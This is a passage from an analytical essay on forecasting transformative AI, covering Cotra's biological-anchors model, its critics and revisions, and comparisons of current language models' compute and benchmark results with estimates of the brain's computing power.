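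The amount of training depends on what she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once whether it was right. A network that runs a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge its plan. The training compute is then

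F × H × N,

where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and N is the number of training examples. From trends in existing networks, Cotra estimated that N grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. Her middle estimate uses a horizon of about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, and implies about 10^14 examples:

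10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

She was most uncertain about the horizon, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Short horizons may be enough for much useful work. A customer service call lasts minutes, for example, but much of what a network must learn to handle one is how to write sensible English, which it can practise one word at a time. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts much longer. But people can learn a complicated new skill over months, and evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes. Training a network to do the same might require examples lasting months or years.

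Using a mixture of horizons doesn't settle what average horizon to assume, because the average depends heavily on the mix. Cotra imagined ten kinds of task, lasting from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. If 80 per cent of the training examples are of the shortest kind, 80 per cent of the rest are of the next kind, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20 per cent at each step, the average is 4.4 years.

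### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more, based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. She called the six hypotheses "biological anchors" and weighted each by her probability that it best describes the compute needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Weight |
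|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the calculation a brain does while growing up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
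| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much calculation as all animal brains did in evolving humans | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent is her probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor takes the least arithmetic. Cotra supposed that a person needs about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s therefore does

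10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

in that time. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the total would be between 10^22 and 10^26. Google had already used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM by 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Cotra did not expect engineers to match a child's efficiency. She estimated that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies also inherit some useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a network has to learn. She multiplied the total by a thousand, an adjustment she admitted was somewhat arbitrary, and got 10^27.

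She then raised the median to 10^28 because she thought that if a few more powers of ten than AlphaStar used were enough to train a system worth trillions of dollars, some rich company would already have built one. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She therefore ruled out totals below 10^23 and gave less weight to those up to 10^27. The argument is reasonable for methods that companies already knew how to use, but weaker if they didn't yet know what to train.

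The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains. A human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, and if researchers could search a similarly compact space, they would need far fewer training examples. Cotra tested this hypothesis on a smaller case, supposing that a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could learn new video games as well as a person does. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same method such a network would have cost only $2.25 million to train. Nobody had produced one despite various attempts, which she considered substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

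For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP/s. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP. The blogger Scott Alexander gives 10^43 in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute about her forecast, and 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but neither is Cotra's figure.

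She treated this anchor as near the top of the plausible range. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than an efficient search would need, and which animals survive often depends on luck. By her figures, AlphaStar's training took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

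### When a developer could afford it

Epoch AI summarises the trends that Cotra projected from 2025 onwards. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years, until it reached 1 per cent of the output of the world's largest economy. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years, with limits on how far each could go. Together these rates multiply what a developer can achieve by

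1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 each year.

This product is the growth in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which at her prices would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 75 million times as much. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 20 years to grow that much, so a developer could afford the training run in about 2045. At these rates, spending would reach its limit in the early 2040s, which makes the date slightly later.

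Cotra's full calculation used all six anchors with a wide range of values around each. It gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She gave 2050 as her overall median. The result depended heavily on her inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance by 2036 was 2 per cent with her most conservative inputs and 45 per cent with her most aggressive.

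Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. With their median inputs, Cotra's model gave a date of about 2090. But they also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and developers had already spent more than that by 2023. Cotra erred in the other direction, since her figure of $1 billion for 2025 was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the largest run so far.

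The superforecasters doubted more than her inputs. Her model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their numbers, but their own forecast was 3.75 per cent. They defined transformative AI as a jump in world economic growth to more than 15 per cent a year, and AI could match people at most tasks without causing such a jump.

Cotra instead moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Among other changes, she allowed for faster chips, lower prices for large buyers and better use of each chip's capacity. By Hadshar's account, these three changes together give between six and fourteen times as much computing per dollar.

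### Karnofsky on small models and upper limits

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's framework in *Forecasting transformative AI* to explain the limits of AI at the time. He compared the computation of AI models with that of animal brains. By that measure, most large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's, and no model had reached 1 per cent of the size of a human brain. He argued that the failings of existing models gave little evidence of what a brain-sized model could do, since nobody had trained one.

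Bostrom had made a similar argument about the programs of the 1970s. The argument makes GPT-3's poor reasoning weaker evidence that neural networks will never reason, but it does not show that a larger network will reason well. The animal labels are also still inexact. Placing GPT-3 just below a mouse describes its computation rather than its abilities, since it wrote fluent English but could not find its way through a maze.

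Karnofsky took the framework to imply that networks 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be within the size range of human brains and could be trained to do whatever people do with about one second of thought. He thought GPT-3 already sounded rather like someone who speaks without thinking. Since the larger networks might earn a lot of money before they could do harder work, he expected them to attract investment that would speed up progress.

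Karnofsky defended the forecast as a way of limiting the possible dates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. Cotra's training run is a wasteful, brute-force way to build an AI. If it would work, the date when someone can afford it is a late estimate, because researchers may find a cheaper way first. Even the evolution anchor, which he considered very conservative, gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

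However, this is an upper limit only if the brute-force method would work and lack of compute is the main obstacle. Karnofsky acknowledged that developers might be unable to set up enough attempts at the important tasks. In the medium-horizon estimate, training takes 10^14 examples of 8.8 hours each, or about 100 billion years of experience. No group of people could supply that, so developers would need simulated tasks realistic enough to teach the right skills. Developers might have enough compute to process the examples long before anyone could provide them.

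### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast, arguing in part that brains and computers use operations too differently for one to measure the other. He used Moravec as a warning, because Moravec had projected a date without knowing what program the computers would run. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake with more steps. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains the objection by saying that scientists in a laboratory and worms eating one another are such different ways of designing a mind that we can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other needs.

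One reply is that Cotra included training, which Moravec's forecast neglected. This is only partly fair, because Moravec expected factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's to do the learning. On his figure for B, such a computer performs 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. Even Cotra's short-horizon estimate is three million times larger. The correction improves the forecast, but it also gives some support to Yudkowsky. If one overlooked factor can change a forecast's requirement a millionfold, nobody can be confident that the new version isn't missing another.

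Another reply is that Cotra's model already allowed for algorithmic progress, so new ideas would simply reduce the compute required. If better algorithms halve that compute every two to three years, a decade of progress would reduce it by a factor of roughly ten to thirty. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He asked whether anyone could use only the methods of 2006 to build a professional-level Go program, given 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In 2006, researchers were just beginning to publish ways of training networks with many layers.

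The challenge is a good one, because an average rate can hide an invention that made a task possible for the first time. But it doesn't rule out using trends. Researchers in 2006 would have had to invent several things to build AlphaGo, and they did so within ten years. A forecaster who had assumed that they would keep inventing things at the usual rate would have been right, though it is difficult to convert those inventions into a number.

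Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the forecast explicitly did not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by brute force, or that the date they could afford to do so was her whole view of when it would arrive. If researchers find a cheaper method in 2035, the forecast is still correct as an upper limit on the arrival date. This defends the forecast as a limit, but most people took from it a median of 2050, which is more informative than a limit, and Yudkowsky's criticism of that median still applies.

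### The assessments of 2026

By 2026 many people in AI thought Cotra's date of 2050 was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that people who expect current methods to succeed now give dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He praises Cotra for seeing that progress would come mainly from larger training runs and tries to explain why her date was wrong. But he is judging her forecast against newer forecasts, which could also be wrong, since neither 2030 nor 2050 has arrived.

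Tom Davidson revised the model in 2023 to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, the comparison showed that each year the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 3.6-fold and algorithms were becoming 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute was growing 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year. With the new rates, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030.

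Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7-fold a year for image classifiers. She lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones. Alexander attributes the error mostly to her choice of rate. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while progress at the frontier was much faster. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the savings grow with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the saving in compute at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

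Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total. He gives the same figure for Epoch AI's growth in actual compute alone. Cotra's own rates imply slower growth of about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, although she expected faster growth before then. The predicted date depends on which rate is used. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and a system near Cotra's middle estimate would need about 10^35, or 10^12 times as much. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log10(g) years.

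| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to gain twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 30 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate for actual compute | 4.8-fold | 18 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate for algorithms | 5.6-fold | 16 |
| Total that Alexander ascribes to Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Epoch AI's rates for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2050 and the last gives 2032, close to the published dates of 2050 and 2030. Alexander is right that faster algorithmic progress makes the largest difference. But faster growth in actual compute makes nearly as large a difference when measured against Cotra's rates after 2025, so more than one bad estimate explains the gap.

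The fastest rate may also be hard to sustain. Twelve years of it would require about three million times as much actual compute as in 2020. If chips improved at Cotra's rate and training runs got no longer, scaling up a run that cost $1 million in 2020 by that much would cost about $120 billion. Spending has grown faster than the 1.4-fold a year she projected. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives fourfold a year for Anthropic's total spending on compute and threefold for OpenAI's, though these totals cover much more than the largest training run. But spending can't grow this fast for long before it reaches a limit like her 1 per cent of national output.

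#### Whether the method failed

A critic who replied to Alexander thought that the method itself had failed and that correcting one input would not fix it. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel out. Five such guesses will typically give an answer within a factor of five. If the forecaster doesn't understand one of the inputs at all, the answer can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other answers of the same kind doesn't help. The critic took the nematodes as a sign that the forecast had this problem, since how much computation worms do has no obvious bearing on how engineers will build a mind.

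This criticism is weak against the evolution anchor, which hardly affects Cotra's median. The three anchors that require the least computing power have 35 per cent of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30 per cent, so the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor with or without the evolution anchor. Alexander similarly says that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. The criticism is much stronger against the horizon length, which varies by a factor of a thousand within that anchor alone, because Cotra had no measurement that could narrow it down.

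Alexander thinks later evidence narrows it down. AI systems can now do many tasks that take people hours, and since they are not yet generally intelligent, he concludes that the short-horizon anchor is wrong. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a network needs for each useful training signal, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She expected that some skills learned from short examples might carry over to longer tasks. A network that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do an hour's work is, if anything, evidence for short horizons. No developer has trained a system with close to the 10^31 FLOP that the short-horizon anchor requires, so the absence of transformative AI can't refute it either.

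The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods came true. Around 2024, developers began to get better results by letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. The critic thinks this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because progress then depended less on the size of the training run. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of OpenAI's models had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. Longer calculation makes every answer more expensive, which limits how long developers can let a model calculate.

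Alexander credits Yudkowsky for the structure of his argument. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed sooner or people would have decades to find better ones. This reasoning doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and if current expectations hold, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late.

Marius Hobbhahn made a less sweeping criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, where he adapted the model. He assumed that a smaller network would be enough and that algorithms would improve faster, and concluded that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. As Alexander quotes him, he also thought the model's forecasts were too certain because it used single values for the rates of progress, which are uncertain and change over time.

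These rates affect the date more than the size of the brain does. In Cotra's model, a network ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, because it takes more compute to run and needs more examples. A tenfold error in B therefore moves the date by five years at her growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, and by two years at 10.7-fold a year.

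## What current systems do with the computing power they use

The forecasts of Moravec, Bostrom and Cotra all depend on how much computing power a capable mind needs. Language models now allow a more direct check. Anyone who knows a model's size can estimate how many calculations it performs each second, then compare that rate with the brain's and the model's abilities with a person's.

### Calculations per second

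In October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released the parameters of Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them at each step. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and runs only four of them at a time, plus one that all steps share. Each active parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so producing one token takes

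2 × 52 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the previous version, Mistral Large 3, at 69 to 138 tokens a second, depending on which company ran it. That model has 41 billion active parameters, so it used between 6 × 10^12 and 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If Mistral Large 4 produces 100 tokens a second, it uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1 per cent of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain.

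At that speed the model also handles language much faster than a person. People read about four words, or five tokens, a second. A copy slowed to human reading speed would need only 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

| Estimate of the brain, in FLOP/s | Share used at 100 tokens a second | Share used at 5 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 100% | 5% |
| 10^14, Moravec | 10% | 0.5% |
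| 10^15, Carlsmith's central judgement | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10^17, Bostrom's upper figure | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

These shares leave out the work of reading the question and of comparing each new token with the text before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The hardware is also much more powerful than a single conversation requires, and it can serve many users at once. In Mistral's published examples, the model runs on eight graphics chips, and eight chips as fast as an H100 can in theory perform nearly 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The model needs that many mainly for their memory, because a trillion parameters fill about a terabyte even at one byte each.

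OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so nobody outside those companies can do this calculation for the most capable systems. To reach 10^15 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, a model would have to use five trillion parameters for each token, nearly a hundred times as many as Mistral Large 4. Even with a published size, the calculation might give too low a figure, because a network that passes its data through some of its layers more than once performs more than two FLOP per parameter for each token. The newsletter Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as this kind of network, calling it "lightly looped".

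A 1-MIPS computer with enough memory would have taken about 29 hours to produce one token of Mistral Large 4's output. Whatever the exact figures, no early AI laboratory could have used such a model.

### Parameters, synapses and knowledge

Mistral Large 4 has about 1 per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses, taking the low estimate of 10^14 synapses. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the builders of AlexNet, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that language models had at most a trillion connections, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that such models might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain.

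The remark is persuasive about factual knowledge, but a model and a person learn under nearly opposite conditions. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience and 10^14 synapses, or 40,000 synapses for every second. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 40 for every parameter. Its training had to fit a huge amount of text into relatively few connections, while a brain has to learn as much as it can from little experience. An algorithm that does the first very well may do the second poorly. The brain's synapses also store how to walk, recognise a voice and catch a ball, so the comparison includes GPT-4's breadth but leaves out most of what a person has learned.

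### Training runs measured in human lifetimes

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in the 32 years that Cotra allowed for growing up. Dividing a model's training compute by this total gives the training compute in human lifetimes. When developers disclose the size of the model and its data, or the hardware and training time, Epoch AI estimates the compute from those figures. Otherwise it often infers the compute from the model's test scores. For models whose training compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

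| Model | Epoch AI's estimate, in FLOP | Basis | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time, low precision | 21 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published size and data, high precision | 38 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models, speculative | 150 | 1.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and company statements, high precision | 460 | 4.6 |
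| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Grok 3's figures and vague company statements | 500 | 5 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's estimate of the total computation may be too high. It puts the training at 246 million hours on H100 chips, at a cost of $490 million. At full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips would have performed 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies they averaged 57 per cent of full speed. In a separate comparison of research spending, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. At those rates, training Grok 4 would have taken 1.3 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 130 to 310 lifetimes, although the total could be higher if the training used 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster.

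Larger training runs may have followed Grok 4's. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run finished 15 months after Grok 4 would have used nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI likely used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments.

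By Carlsmith's central figure, these models needed tens or hundreds of times as much calculation as a person needs to grow up. By Bostrom's upper figure, GPT-4 needed only a fifth as much as a person. If Hinton is right that GPT-4 knows as much as hundreds of people, the 21 lifetimes of calculation it needed by Carlsmith's figure is a modest amount for its knowledge, but a large amount for its ability to learn something new, which a child has after far less than one lifetime.

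### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to distinguish flexibility from knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on the puzzles, released a third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The system has to try actions to work out what each control does and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to later levels. The score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

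The best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent at the release, according to the foundation's April revision. In July the foundation scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. In September it reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, using different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier steps.

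The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with older models' results under less favourable conditions. The higher score is still useful evidence of what Astra can do, since people can also remember their earlier moves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

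This is the best evidence that a current system can learn unfamiliar tasks roughly as efficiently as people do. Astra could not have read the solutions to hidden games on the internet. It also writes programs and proves theorems, unlike the small puzzle solvers that use a separate network for each kind of puzzle. However, the games are small and respond immediately to every move, and players can tell when they have won. Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar games, and by Chollet's definition some of its skill would then come from preparation. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was generally intelligent.

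### Tasks that take people hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the Berkeley research group METR, rates models mainly by their 50 per cent time horizon. METR usually pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete rather than how long it can work alone.

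*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

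Changes in method also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR (2026) later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. These changes are small compared with the growth from minutes to hours, but they matter when judging whether progress has recently sped up.

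A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure.

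Most models do well on long tasks by writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests what Astra can do without it and estimates a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The tests were almost too easy for the model, and the true figure could be from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

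For these narrow test questions, at least, a machine seems to need far less computation than a person's brain performs while answering them. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would use about 10^14 FLOP to read a question of 1,000 tokens, and little more to give a short answer. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour, or 18,000 times as much. Even if Astra uses a hundred times as much computation per token, the brain's total would still be 180 times larger.

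### What the systems still do badly

#### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter, but nobody has measured the horizon at 95 or 99 per cent. METR says this would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

Suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task. If it completes half of all 12-hour tasks, it completes 80 per cent of tasks that take about 4 hours, but 99 per cent only of those that take about 10 minutes. Real failures are less random than this. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a system can do will therefore find it more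 reliable than this calculation implies.

Marcus also pointed out that METR tests software work, which is not general intelligence, and doubted that the model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR largely agrees about the limits. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and has found that models do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

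Tests closer to ordinary work support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of general capability. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.6 per cent of tasks in OpenAI's own simulation, taking about 40 minutes on each.

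Current systems have also had difficulty with research that depends on finding new improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let six AI models try to improve on a late version of the volunteers' work, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1 per cent. People therefore achieved more per dollar than the models did at the larger budgets, though the experiment did not include the latest models.

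#### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer has released it. The model can use anything in the text it is currently processing, which can be up to a million tokens long for Mistral Large 4, but it keeps none of this afterwards unless another program saves notes for it. Learning a matching rule alters a honeybee's synapses, but a model that has worked out how to play a game starts its next conversation unchanged.

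This may explain part of the gap between tests and jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. After a few months, an employee has experience with the project. Notes can replace some of that experience, and the large difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests how much a better record of earlier steps can help. It is still unclear how far notes can replace lasting changes to the network.

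#### Data needed for each skill

A person reading four words a second for eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to read the text that trained Llama 3.1-405B. Children learn to speak from far less language. Some of the difference comes from what babies inherit, and some from the fact that the model covers much more than one person learns, including dozens of languages and most of the sciences.

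Yann LeCun, whose team built the digit reader of 1989, thinks word counts leave out most of what a child learns from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10^15 bytes through the optic nerves, at 20 million bytes a second. A large language model's training text came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, roughly a fiftieth as much. His rate for the optic nerves may be too high. Moravec described a million fibres from each eye signalling about ten times a second, which at one bit per signal is about an eighth of LeCun's rate. That would still give the child several times as much data as the model.

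LeCun concludes that systems trained mainly on text cannot acquire an ordinary understanding of the physical world. According to the French magazine *Alliancy*, he still held in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has a good argument for training on video and action, but the number of bytes doesn't prove that a mind needs them. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason.

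#### Physical skill

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for only a short time, leaving the brain much less efficient at reasoning.

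The paradox fits current systems well, since they reached expert level in mathematics and programming before any robot could do a household's chores as dependably as a person. It is also a reason not to generalise from language to other abilities. If the brain is inefficient at reasoning and efficient at movement, a machine could match people at reasoning with a hundredth of the brain's computing power but need most of the brain's computing power to match them at movement.

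Robots provide some evidence that computing power isn't the immediate obstacle. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence described π0, a network of about 3 billion parameters that controls robot arms and can fold laundry and clear tables. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings and ran it on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card that nearly matches Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain. The card ran the network quickly, but the robot still had nothing like a person's general dexterity. Recordings of robots at work are far scarcer than text, so data and methods seem to be what's lacking, unless the brain needs far more computing power than Moravec estimated.

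### Whether these systems refute the brain-scale requirement

This evidence could mean that the brain-scale requirement is already false, or nearly so. A single model can both write programs and learn an unfamiliar game, and a model whose size is public handles text in more than 160 languages with about 1 per cent of the computing power that Carlsmith considers probably enough for a brain. If such breadth counts as flexible general intelligence, then that intelligence needs far less than B.

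However, the evidence for breadth and the evidence for low computing power come mostly from different models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many calculations Astra performs, and Mistral Large 4 has no comparable record on ARC-AGI-3. The conclusion also depends on B. If the brain performs only 10^13 useful operations per second, Mistral Large 4 running at full speed already matches it, and its success would be consistent with the requirement.

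On the opposing reading, these systems are impressive but not flexibly general. A person who could not retain anything from one day to the next, or learn to use a new kitchen, would lack ordinary human flexibility. On this view, there is not yet a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires computing power close to the brain's. But most of the known weaknesses don't seem like ones a faster computer would fix. Running a model with fixed parameters ten times faster would not make it retain information from last week. The weaknesses are therefore compatible with the claim but are not evidence for it.

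Another objection is that the models rely on the results of human thought. Billions of people produced the text they were trained on, and a machine that has learned those people's conclusions can skip the work of reaching them. This could well reduce the compute needed to run a model, just as using calculus takes a student far less effort than inventing it took. But people rely on earlier work too. No one raised without language or teachers would rediscover algebra, and we don't conclude that students lack general intelligence because they learned calculus instead of inventing it. The objection is strongest for answers that resemble something in the training text and weakest for the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. The hundreds of lifetimes of compute used in training don't support the requirement either, because it concerns what a finished mind needs to act.

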